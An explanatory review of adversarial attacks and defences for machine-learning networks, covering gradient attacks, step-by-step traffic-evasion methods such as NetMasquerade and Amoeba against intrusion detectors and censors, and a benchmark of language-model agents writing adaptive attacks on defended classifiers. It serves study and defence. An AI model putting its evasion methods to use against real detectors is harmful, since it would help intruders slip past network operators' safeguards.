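# Adversarial attacks and defences in machine-learning-powered networks: where attack cost, transferability and attacks beyond classification are heading

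## The 2023 forecast and the terms needed to judge it

Running a communication network requires many decisions, such as whether a flow of packets belongs to an attack, how a transmitter has encoded its signal, how much power each phone in a cell should get, and how fast a server may send. For decades, engineers wrote rules and formulas for these decisions. In a machine-learning-powered network, models trained on examples make some of them instead. Most of these models are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions with weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples.

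Classification, regression and control differ in what the model outputs. A classifier outputs one label from a fixed set. For example, a radio receiver may use a neural network to recognise a signal's modulation, the scheme the transmitter used to turn bits into radio waves. A regression model outputs one or more numbers. It can predict the transmit power for each user of a massive MIMO base station, which uses a large array of antennas to serve many users at once. A control model outputs actions repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. A learned congestion controller, for example, sets a sender's rate from recent delay and packet loss, and the new rate then affects both.

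A slight change to the input, in the right direction, can make any of these models produce a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The idea is older than deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to spam filters, where Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that slight edits to a message could get it past a linear classifier. It drew wide attention only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues had fooled strong image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice.

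### The forecast and its reasons

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 220 papers on adversarial attacks and defences. In a single sentence on the future of attacks, they expected further work to lower the cost of attacks, make them transfer better across datasets and models, and extend them to more deep-learning tasks. An attack transfers when an adversarial example built on one model also causes errors in another, which matters to anyone who cannot access the target model.

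The forecast gives no date or numbers and doesn't specify which cost should fall. The March preprint, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), emphasised image classifiers. The September journal version focused more on communications and added many examples from radio, traffic classification and intrusion detection, but the forecast stayed the same. The forecast therefore began as an expectation about attacks that researchers had mostly built for images, and it may or may not apply to networks.

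The forecast is based on a trade-off between four properties of an attack: effectiveness (how often it works), imperceptibility, complexity (mostly computing time) and transferability. Improving one tends to worsen another. Wang and colleagues use this trade-off to judge three families of attack.

Gradient-based attacks follow the slope of the model's error with respect to its input. According to the survey, they have high success rates and transfer well, but they take a lot of computing. They also suffer from "gradient saturation", in which the slope becomes too flat to give a useful direction, for instance where a model is very sure of its answer. Attacks based on constrained optimisation treat finding a good change to the input as a mathematical problem with a limit on the change's size. These attacks transfer well and stay well hidden, but Wang and colleagues think their slowness makes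 them hard to use when time is short, as it often is in a network. Search-based attacks try changes and keep the ones that help, without using a gradient. Wang and colleagues rate them as highly transferable and usable beyond image classification. However, the number of trials climbs steeply on complex data, a good starting point is hard to find, and researchers have mainly used the method to start or refine other attacks.

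These verdicts support some parts of the forecast better than others. The survey lists computing time as a drawback of every attack family, so it is natural to expect attacks that need less of it. Transferability is rated as good for every family, yet the forecast is for improvement. The ratings may refer to transfer between models trained on the same images, while the forecast concerns transfer between different datasets, which is much harder, but the survey does not make this clear. Extension to new tasks is the only open issue listed for attacks in the preprint's summary table. Such work had already begun, since the journal version cites attacks on power allocation and radio beam prediction, both regression problems, so the open question was how far it would spread.

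### What defenders still had to solve

Wang and colleagues describe four problems for defenders and discuss overhead at the greatest length. Adversarial training, which feeds a model adversarial examples while it learns, reruns an attack in every pass through the data. Other defences add layers or whole extra models. One defence they cite, a classifier based on the mathematics of optimal transport, almost triples the training time. Robust models also tend to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, and operators have to update and retrain them as new attacks appear. Wang and colleagues review many ways to reduce these drawbacks, such as retraining only part of a model, and find that they ease the trade-off without removing it.

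Then there is the cause of the fragility, which nobody has settled. The survey discusses it in terms of Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous at x if some constant C exists such that, for every z close to x,

‖f(z) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖z − x‖

With a Lipschitz constant of C = 2, a change of 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.2. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers see the lack of such a constant as the root cause of adversarial vulnerability. This cannot be literally true, because the usual neural networks do have one over any bounded range of inputs. But the constant can be enormous, and a large C describes fragility more than it explains why training produces it. This gap in understanding affects defences. Gradient masking, for example, hides or flattens the slope an attacker would follow but leaves the boundary between the classes where it was, so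 attacks that need no gradient still work.

Provable defences offer a guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. One way to get such a guarantee is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. According to the survey, provable methods work on shallow networks and on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of picture, but deteriorate on ImageNet, which has a thousand. They are also hard to move from one model or dataset to another. However, the survey's example of a provable approach is training against the PGD attack, which comes with no proof, so its remarks on provable defences mix methods that carry a guarantee with methods that don't.

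The remaining problem is dependence on data. It affects detectors, which learn from collected examples and try to catch adversarial inputs before they reach the model. Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of what detectors should look for, and an attacker who knows how a detector works can easily evade it. Wang and colleagues recommend combining detection with a more robust model.

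Later surveys support the defence half of this agenda much more than the attack half. Tekeste and colleagues (2026) ask for shared benchmarks and less computationally demanding adversarial training of very large models within one or two years, certified defences that scale within three to five, and after that a theory of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. These requests repeat the agenda's concerns about overhead, scalability and the missing explanation, and add dates. In *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) identify the same gaps in intrusion detection: unexplained causes, defences that need too much computation, and defences that fail outside the setting they came from. Tekeste and colleagues do not list attacks that need fewer resources or transfer better among their research priorities. The new danger they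 single out is the manipulation, over long chains of steps, of software agents built on language models. Ennaji and colleagues do discuss transfer, but as a difficulty for defenders. It is also doubtful how much weight the 2026 survey deserves on networks, since Tekeste and colleagues concede that image classification and language processing largely shaped their taxonomy.

### The attacker's problem in formulas

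Let x be the input, y the correct output, f the model and L a loss, meaning a number that grows as the model does worse at its task. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and p determines how the change is measured. With p = ∞, no single feature may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the straight-line length of the change may not exceed ε. With p = 0, at most ε features may change.

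Wang and colleagues state the goal for a classifier, where an attack succeeds once the predicted class differs from the original one. A general loss L also covers other tasks. For power allocation, L can be the amount by which the predicted powers exceed the base station's limit; for congestion control, it can be the throughput that a connection loses over its lifetime. Because these losses vary by degree, reporting an attack success rate for a regression or control task requires choosing a threshold for success, and that choice affects the rate.

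Two gradient attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the list of slopes of the loss, one per feature, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each, up or down. Every feature with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, repeats the move in smaller steps:

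xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), y)))

The step size α is at most ε. If a step leaves the region that the budget allows around the original x, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point in that region.

A toy detector shows the difference. It scores a traffic flow on two scaled features. The packet rate, x₁, is measured relative to the rate at which the detector starts flagging flows with normal-sized packets. The mean packet size, x₂, is measured relative to normal, and deviations in either direction raise the score. The score is s = x₁ + 4x₂², and the detector flags the flow when s is zero or more. For a malicious flow, a standard loss is L = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as the score falls. The attacker starts at (0.3, 0.1) and may move each feature by up to ε = 0.4. At the start, the slopes of the loss with respect to x₁ and x₂ are about −0.42 and −0.33. Both are negative, which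 suggests lowering both features to raise the loss.

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | Score s | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | flagged |
| FGSM, one step of 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.26 | 0.57 | flagged |
| PGD, first step of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | flagged |
| PGD, second step | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 | flagged |
| PGD, third step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | flagged |
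| PGD, fourth step | −0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.74 | passes |

FGSM overshoots, changing the packet size from slightly too large to much too small, which the detector also treats as suspicious. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it stops changing the packet size once it is normal. A fifth step would take x₁ to −0.2, outside the budget, and the projection would return it to −0.1. PGD needs four gradient computations to FGSM's one. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally, with PGD succeeding more often under the same budget but taking longer to run.

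The example takes place in feature space, among the numbers that the detector computes, but a real attacker works in traffic space and can only add, delay, pad or split packets. Sending the same data in smaller packets takes more packets, so lowering x₂ raises x₁ unless the whole flow slows down. Ennaji and colleagues find that published attacks on intrusion detectors often ignore such dependencies. Some also break protocol rules or the order of events, for example by acknowledging data that has not yet arrived. A bound on the norm of the feature changes is therefore a poor budget for traffic. Added bytes and delay are better measures, together with a check that the malicious flow still does its job. The formula suits radio better, because the square of the 2-norm of a sampled signal is proportional to its energy. Since nobody looks at the packets or the waveform, "imperceptible" has to mean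 that the traffic still resembles normal traffic, or that the disturbance is faint compared with the signal.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute the slopes directly, as in the table. The survey gives a compromised server and a rogue employee as examples of how attackers get this access. Wang and colleagues say white-box attacks are arguably the rarest kind in practice. Researchers run them mainly as a stress test, since a model that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the others.

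With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and observe the outputs. If the model returns its score, the attacker can still estimate the slopes by nudging each feature up, then down, and comparing the two scores. This takes four queries per step for the toy detector, or sixteen for the whole PGD attack. With eighty features, it would take 160 per step. Natural evolution strategies, a method that Wang and colleagues describe for attacks on intrusion detectors, estimates the slope from scores without first training a substitute model.

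Hard-label access is the poorest form of black-box access, because only the final decision comes back. In the table, the hard-label attacker would see "flagged" at the start and after each of the first three PGD steps, with no hint of having moved closer. (Wang and colleagues call such attacks decision-based, and use "grey-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge of the model.)

An attacker can also avoid working on the target directly by training or obtaining a surrogate model, running a white-box attack on it, and relying on the attack transferring to the target. The surveys disagree about how easy this is. Wang and colleagues argue that the necessary information is relatively easy to get, because the best classifiers share well-known architectures and the same loss function, and because queries can supply the training data for a surrogate. Ennaji and colleagues object that many papers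 never explain where the surrogate comes from, and that free querying of a real intrusion detector is unlikely. Both positions seem defensible, but for different systems. Anyone who pays can query a commercial classification service, whereas an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the operator's console, so the attacker cannot see its decisions unless it also blocks traffic.

### Five kinds of cost

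Wang and colleagues nearly always mean computing time when they call an attack costly. Tekeste and colleagues include both queries and computing resources in the attacker's budget, and want researchers to report both. For networks, these two measures are still not enough, and five costs need to be accounted for separately.

Queries are the easiest to count. On a network they are also called probes, and each one takes time and gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. Computing time is the time spent calculating gradients, running searches and training surrogate models. An hour of preparation before an attack may not matter, but during the attack even a few milliseconds can be too long if the radio channel changes before the perturbation is ready.

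For attacks over the air, researchers express signal power as the ratio of the perturbation's power to the signal's, in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on Wi-Fi fingerprinting, which recognises a location from the way signals arrive there. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at around −18 dB, or about 1.6% of the signal's power. Traffic attacks have no such ratio, so researchers use padding and delay instead.

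Ennaji and colleagues provide a usable checklist for prior knowledge: what the attacker knows about the features, whether they can read or even modify the training data, how much they know about the architecture and parameters, whether they can see outputs, and how many queries the system allows. Attack cost also includes human expertise, which is hard to measure because skilled hours are hard to compare between attacks. Wang and colleagues describe gradient-free attacks as drawing on human intuition and expert knowledge, and someone must also write the code that turns a change in feature space into valid packets.

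Reducing one of the five components of attack cost can increase another. A surrogate reduces the number of queries but needs computing time and data close to the target's training data. A universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on most inputs, is computed once beforehand, which leaves little to do at the time of attack. A claim that attack cost has fallen should therefore cover all five components. For example, a method that needs ten queries instead of ten thousand, but also requires the operator's own traffic records, lowers the cost only for an insider.

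## Evading a traffic detector that only passes or drops packets

An inline detector that drops traffic it classifies as malicious reveals its decisions to the sender, because a dropped packet gets no reply. This gives an attacker hard-label access, and the main concern is then how many attempts evasion takes.

Researchers had already tried to attack image classifiers with fewer queries. Square Attack, from 2020, randomly perturbs small patches of a picture until the classifier makes a mistake. Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023), in *Amoeba*, argue that such methods do not carry over to traffic, because the attacker doesn't know which features the detector computes and must produce valid packets.

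*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that changes the packets themselves. The attacker controls a botnet on the public internet, and the detector sits on the link into the victim's network. The detector uses packet sizes and delays and ignores the contents, so it also works on encrypted traffic. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's model, features or training data, but can send probes to hosts behind the detector. Each probe has the sizes and timing of the malicious flow without its harmful contents. If a reply arrives within a time limit, the attacker infers that the probe passed; otherwise, the attacker infers that the detector dropped it.

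### How NetMasquerade disguises a flow

In the first stage, which doesn't involve the target, Liu and colleagues train a model of ordinary traffic, Traffic-BERT, on more than a million flows that the MAWI project recorded on an internet backbone in June 2023. Traffic-BERT adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Instead of words, it receives two parallel sequences per flow, the packet sizes and the delays between packets. Both have a fixed length of 512, so short flows need padding and long ones are split into overlapping windows. Training selects 15% of the positions, blanks out most of them in both sequences at once, and adjusts the model until it fills them with plausible values. An extra attention layer connects the two sequences, so the model can use nearby packet sizes as well as nearby delays to fill in a missing delay.

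The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner) improves its choices by trial and reward. At each step, the learner edits the malicious flow by either changing the delay before an existing packet or inserting a dummy packet, which the receiving host will discard. A flow of n packets has n delays to change and n + 1 places for a dummy, which gives 2n + 1 choices. The learner picks only the position, and Traffic-BERT then fills in a value typical of ordinary traffic at that point. The original packets keep their sizes and contents.

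This division of labour is based on the idea that ordinary flows resemble one another more than malicious flows do. Moving a malicious flow towards the region where ordinary flows cluster should therefore help against many detectors, and the learner needs the pass-or-drop signal only to find out which edits move the flow far enough.

After each step, the learner receives the reward

r = r_E + β · r_D + γ · r_M

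The first term, r_E, measures evasion. It is the difference between the number of original packets that pass after the edit and the number that passed before it, divided by the number of packets in the original flow. Dummy packets don't count. Liu and colleagues call the other two terms penalties and weight them by β (between 0.01 and 0.1) and γ (between 0 and 0.2).

The dissimilarity penalty r_D is −1 for every step, so each edit reduces the total reward by β. Suppose that β is 0.05 and γ is 0, and that the detector drops all 100 packets of a flow. The first edit gets no packets through, so its reward is −0.05. The second gets all 100 through, so its reward is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, for a total of 0.90. A disguise that needs ten edits for the same result has a total reward of only 0.50. Training therefore favours disguises with fewer edits, which are also quicker to produce and harder to notice.

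The effectiveness penalty r_M discourages changes that would defeat the purpose of the attack. A flood of requests that is slowed too much may pass the detector, but it no longer does harm. For floods, Liu and colleagues set r_M to the flow's sending rate, so the term rewards speed, although it is called a penalty. For attacks whose harm lies in their contents, such as phishing, they set it to zero because the edits don't change the contents. For two kinds of flood, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bandwidth distributions before and after the disguise was 0.009 and 0.013, where zero means identical distributions.

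Editing stops after a fixed number of steps, never more than ten, or once the evasion reward passes a threshold. The trained learner no longer needs feedback from the target. It estimates its expected reward and stops when the estimate is high enough.

### Computing time, probes and speed

Training Traffic-BERT took about 75 hours on a server with a single A100 graphics processor. The training uses only public data, so an attacker can finish it long before the attack. The reinforcement learning typically took about an hour, including the time to send probes and wait for replies.

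Learning which positions to choose takes an hour and, on average, contributes more to the attack's success than Traffic-BERT, the model of ordinary traffic, which takes 75 hours to train. Liu and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, on eight kinds of malicious traffic and two detectors. Averaging their results gives a success rate of about 98% for the full method. The rate fell to 72% when the average value from the same flow replaced Traffic-BERT's suggestions, and to 43% when Traffic-BERT was kept but positions were chosen at random. Skipping the 75-hour stage is still risky. Against one detector, the version with average values succeeded on only 0.9% of a scan for software vulnerabilities, compared with 97.4% for the full method.

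NetMasquerade's training usually settled after 1,000 to 2,000 probes, though spam needed more against one detector. Against NetBeacon, a detector built from decision trees that can run inside a network switch, it reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000. If the final rate was near the overall 98% against NetBeacon, these correspond to success rates of roughly 35%, 69% and 87%.

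Liu and colleagues note that a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows per second, and that their probes stay below the level at which common products warn of scanning. But an operator who reads the log of dropped flows might still notice the attack being prepared. The detector has classified every dropped probe as malicious, and most probes presumably fail early in training.

Once trained, NetMasquerade produced about 4,200 disguised packets per second. Amoeba, an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning, produced about 300. NetMasquerade was on average almost 70 times as fast as Traffic Manipulator, an earlier attack that searches for a disguise flow by flow.

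### Success against six detectors

Liu and colleagues replayed twelve kinds of malicious traffic (two scans, two floods, four botnets and four encrypted web attacks) against six detectors. The success rate is the share of malicious flows that the detector misses. The last column shows results for a simple method that randomises delays and injects extra packets, using the same number of edits as NetMasquerade.

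| Detector | How it works | NetMasquerade | Amoeba | Traffic Manipulator | Random delays and extra packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | frequency patterns in a flow | 98.8% | 96.3% | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| FlowLens | random forest on packet distributions | 97.2% | 94.2% | 40.2% | 52.9% |
| NetBeacon | decision trees | 98.1% | about 85% | 48.5% | 39.2% |
| Vanilla + RNN | recurrent network on sizes and delays | 97.8% | 80.3% | 27.0% | 44.9% |
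| CICFlowMeter + MLP | neural network on over 80 flow features | 96.3% | 79.7% | 33.7% | 50.3% |
| Kitsune | learns normal traffic, flags deviations | 91.8% | 65.0% | about 80% | 41.6% |

(The two approximate values follow from the improvements that Liu and colleagues report over the best earlier attack.)

The headline figure of 96.65% is the average of the NetMasquerade column. It uses the table's value for Kitsune, 91.77%, which matches the average of the twelve individual Kitsune results. The paper's text gives 99.1% instead, which would raise the overall average to 97.9%. That looks like a slip, since 99.1% is the result for a single botnet, Storm. The paper also mentions 80 attack scenarios, but the average covers only 72. The other eight are apparently the tests against BARS, a certified defence, where attack success also stayed high.

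Spam was the hardest traffic to disguise, with success as low as 74.8% against CICFlowMeter. Amoeba's average trails NetMasquerade's partly because of the scoring. In two of its twelve tests against CICFlowMeter, Amoeba produced packets of illegal size, and the average counts both tests as zero. In the other ten, Amoeba succeeded 95.6% of the time and NetMasquerade 98.3%. Counting unusable packets as failures is fair, but the table then reflects where Amoeba can run more than how well it fools a model.

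Liu and colleagues ran all of these experiments in a laboratory, using recorded traffic and detectors they had trained themselves, most of them on equal numbers of malicious and ordinary flows. They did not attack any detection system in operation, so the results provide little evidence about commercial products, which may combine such a model with other checks.

### What Amoeba and Traffic Manipulator need

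Liu, Diallo and Patras designed Amoeba for people who want to get past a censor. It disguises traffic from Tor, an anonymity network, and V2Ray, a tool that hides traffic inside ordinary encrypted connections. Its learner chooses how much to pad, cut or delay each packet. The reward depends on the censor's decision on the flow so far, with penalties for padding and delay. Six kinds of classifier recognised the undisguised traffic almost perfectly, but on average about 94% of disguised flows got through.

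Amoeba queried the classifier at each of its 300,000 training steps. When Liu, Diallo and Patras withheld 90% of the answers, leaving 30,000 queries, average success was still 79%. NetMasquerade used far fewer probes, 1,000 to 2,000, but the two counts are not strictly comparable because the detectors and traffic differ.

Amoeba also needs the receiving end to reassemble the cut packets and remove the padding. A proxy abroad can be set up to do this, but a spammer can't rely on the victim's mail server to do it. Failed attempts during training can get ports or addresses blocked, so Liu, Diallo and Patras assume the attacker has many addresses on both sides of the censor. Padding also made up between 39% and 65% of the data sent for most classifiers.

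Speed is another obstacle, because each decision took 0.37 milliseconds on an older graphics processor and about two thirds of the gaps between packets were shorter. Liu, Diallo and Patras suggest preparing disguises in advance and fitting the real data into them. On the Tor traffic, this raised the share of padding to 61–76%, and the added delays made up 38–63% of the total time.

Traffic Manipulator, the attack in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020), sends the detector no queries. It first finds target feature values by training two neural networks against each other. One generates values close to those of the malicious traffic, while the other tries to distinguish them from those of ordinary traffic and so serves as a surrogate for the detector. A search then adjusts delays and adds packets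 to bring the real traffic's features as close as possible to the target values, within limits on extra packets and time.

The attacker needs ordinary traffic from a network under their control and, ideally, the detector's own method of computing features. Han and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to know this method because developers often publish their features. Otherwise, the attacker has to build a substitute from general knowledge. The results in the table suggest that knowing the detector's features matters. Liu and colleagues ran Traffic Manipulator with Kitsune's features throughout, and it succeeded about 80% of the time against Kitsune but only 27% to 58% against the other five detectors.

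### NetGuise and the problem of not knowing the next packet

A newer attack, *NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026), also works without probes. The target is again a censor, which decides after the first 30 packets of a connection. NetGuise trains on local surrogate models with independently collected traffic. It may only pad and delay packets, so it cannot add dummy packets or cut existing ones. The goal is also stricter, because a blocked flow has to pass for one particular permitted application, such as video streaming.

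With access to all 30 packets in advance, NetGuise had a success rate of 82.0% on VPN traffic and 81.8% on mobile traffic. Amoeba reached 61.7% and 64.0%, and a version of PANTS, an attack that uses a constraint solver to keep traffic valid, did about as well as Amoeba on VPN traffic. Wu and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a live connection would have to hold back 30 packets before sending the first. When NetGuise had to finalise each packet without access to the next one, its success rate fell to 33.2% on VPN traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic. Amoeba reached 13.9% and 1.6%, even though it could query the classifier at every packet. However, the rules prevented Amoeba from cutting packets, which is central to its design.

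NetMasquerade might suffer a similar drop, since it also starts from a complete flow. This requirement hardly matters for a scan or a flood, because the attacker can script all the traffic beforehand. But when an intruder controls a hacked server by remote commands, the flow depends on the server's replies, whose size and timing nobody knows in advance. NetMasquerade's near-perfect results on recorded traffic of this kind may therefore be too optimistic for live use.

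### If the defender hides, changes or blocks

NetMasquerade needs visible feedback, so only for detectors that drop traffic does it resolve the doubt Ennaji and colleagues raised about free querying. Against a detector that only sends alerts, attackers are left with methods that don't use probes, and Traffic Manipulator did much worse in the table when it lacked the right features. Occasional wrong feedback is less of a problem. When Liu and colleagues falsified 5% of the pass-or-drop signals, the attack's success rate fell by 6.3 percentage points on average. At 30%, it fell further, but not drastically. A defender would therefore have to falsify many signals to mislead the attacker, and would do harm by letting malicious flows through or dropping legitimate ones.

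Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that training assumes a fixed decision boundary. They suggest that defenders randomly vary the model's structure or parameters, so the attacker would have to fool many models at once, but leave this to future work.

The best evidence on evading a censor that retrains comes from NetGuise. Over four rounds, Wu and colleagues retrained the censor on disguised traffic and then retrained NetGuise against the new censor. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round and to 43.5% after the fourth, with a smaller drop each time. The censor did better by examining 100 packets instead of 30, which left its accuracy on undisguised traffic unchanged. NetGuise's success rate then fell to 26.1%, because it had altered only the first 30 packets. In both tests, NetGuise had the advantage of knowing those packets in advance.

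It isn't clear how far this applies to NetMasquerade. Its attacker can retrain in about an hour, but the defender must first find out which of the flows that passed were malicious.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the defender drops or slows suspicious traffic and never blocks the source. They argue that many legitimate users may share one address, so blocking it would cut them all off, and they cite the default settings of open-source detectors. The assumption is reasonable for a public website, but less so for a company network that expects few outside connections. If an operator there blocked a source after a handful of dropped flows, hundreds of failed probes would use up many addresses. A botnet may have enough, but the attack would then require a sufficiently large botnet as well as many probes.

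### Do real attackers need any of this?

Apruzzese and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object that real attackers use methods that take less effort. Results for the comparison methods in the NetMasquerade experiments partly support this objection. Randomising the delays, which existing attack tools already do, succeeded about 16% of the time on average. Also injecting packets raised that to about 47%, without any probes or training. A spammer who sends a million messages may accept losing half of them. These simple methods may also have been held back by the limit of ten edits, which an attacker who doesn't care about stealth could ignore.

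NetMasquerade needs no gradients from its target. It computes them only for its own networks, which a rented graphics processor can handle. Expertise is a bigger hurdle than computing power, but mostly for whoever builds the attack first. Liu and colleagues have published their source code, so a later attacker would mainly have to adapt it. The gain is also largest where losing half the flows is unacceptable, for example when an intruder has to keep a single connection open for weeks and one alarm could end the operation.

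These replies show that such an attack could be worthwhile, but not that anyone has used one. The objection seems weakest for censorship. People evading censors face the same opponent for years, already rely on volunteer-maintained tools like V2Ray, and can arrange for a cooperating server at the other end of the connection.

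## Language-model agents that write attacks on defended classifiers

Published attack code saves later attackers most of the design work, but only while the target stays the same. Once someone adds a defence, the old attack may stop working, and a skilled person has to find out why and design another. This work falls under human expertise, one of the five kinds of cost. Language-model agents might reduce that cost. These agents are language models connected to tools, so they can read files, write and run programs, and use the results to decide what to do next.

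### Why each defence has needed its own attack

An adaptive attack is designed against a finished defence by someone who knows how that defence works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that anyone proposing a defence must try to attack it this way, because a strong defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

A standard attack may not be enough to test a defence. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the model classifies the picture. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect, since both round to 0.5. The slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is a case of gradient masking. But the model is no safer. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise the pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the defence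 roughly triples the change.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around such defences. If g is the rounding step, the attacker uses

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), computed at z = g(x)

The attacker keeps the rounding when running the model but computes the gradients as if rounding left every pixel unchanged. This works because the rounded picture, g(x), is close to the original, x. It doesn't help against a defence that alters the picture at random, where the attacker has to average the gradients over many random draws. If a separate detector rejects suspicious pictures, the attack must fool the detector too.

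Adapting attacks to particular defences has taken specialists' time. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but these were often borrowed from work on an earlier defence and not adjusted enough. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and the code, guessed where the weakness lay, wrote a loss function to exploit it, chose a method to maximise that loss, and started again if the attack failed. They used only known techniques, but needed judgement to combine them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

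That conclusion soon looked too strong. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) treated adaptive attacks as combinations of reusable parts and had a program search for the best combination. They compared this search with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, on 24 defences. The search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of them and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Such a search can only combine parts that people have already defined, a limit that in principle doesn't apply to an agent that writes its own code.

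### What the benchmark asks of an agent

Tramèr and Carlini later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can do this work. The researchers started with 612,495 research papers posted over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and a language model picked out 1,652 that might describe defences. The researchers then chose 211 by hand that had public code and sufficiently different methods. They left out most variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others.

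The code for most of the 211 papers would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers got the code from 46 papers to work, which gave 51 implementations because some papers describe several defences and some defences have more than one version. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published methods to be as easy to analyse as possible, bringing the total to 75.

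An agent with white-box access can receive the paper describing the defence, the source code, a correct implementation of how the defended model processes an image, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of all 1,000 within the budget, which limits the change in any pixel value to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and to 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Surprisingly, providing the paper didn't help and sometimes made results worse, apparently because agents got stuck before its description of the defence became useful.

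Carlini and colleagues divided the job into four stages, based on how a human expert would proceed. The best single agent of March 2025 was based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column shows for how many of the 51 real defences it completed each stage.

| Stage | What the agent has to produce | Defences passed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities | 31 |
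| Obtain a gradient | a version of that function with usable slopes | 22 |
| Single-step attack (FGSM) | evidence that the slopes point in a helpful direction | 13 |
| Repeated attack (PGD) | the final adversarial images | 11 |

A defence counts as broken if the attack reduces the model's accuracy to below half its accuracy on unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report each defended model's accuracy under attack, because a single threshold hides partial successes. They also warn that breaking an implementation in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published method is useless, since they may have run it with poor settings.

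### Success on teaching code and on research code

In July 2025, the same five researchers published an updated version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) with results for Claude Opus 4, then a new model, and for an ensemble of agents. The ensemble presumably counts as breaking a defence if at least one of its agents breaks it.

| Agent | Results from | Teaching-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
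|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Small differences in this table are unreliable, since the March version gives two different counts of the real-code defences Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke, six in one place and nine in another. But the gap between the columns is large for every agent, and success on teaching code is a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 perform almost equally well on teaching code, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences in real code.

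Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of attacking real code, and the stage counts from March support this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 real defences, and in 29 of those cases it failed before it had a usable gradient. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code, which the agent has to rewrite as operations that a neural-network library can handle. The vulnerable part may also be surrounded by a thousand lines of unrelated code. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that summed the input pixels. The program ran, but the resulting gradient was useless for an attack.

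Old software was another obstacle. Sixteen of the real defences use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent in the March tests broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Leaving these sixteen out would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 11 of 51 to 11 of 35, or 31%, still well below its 54% on teaching code.

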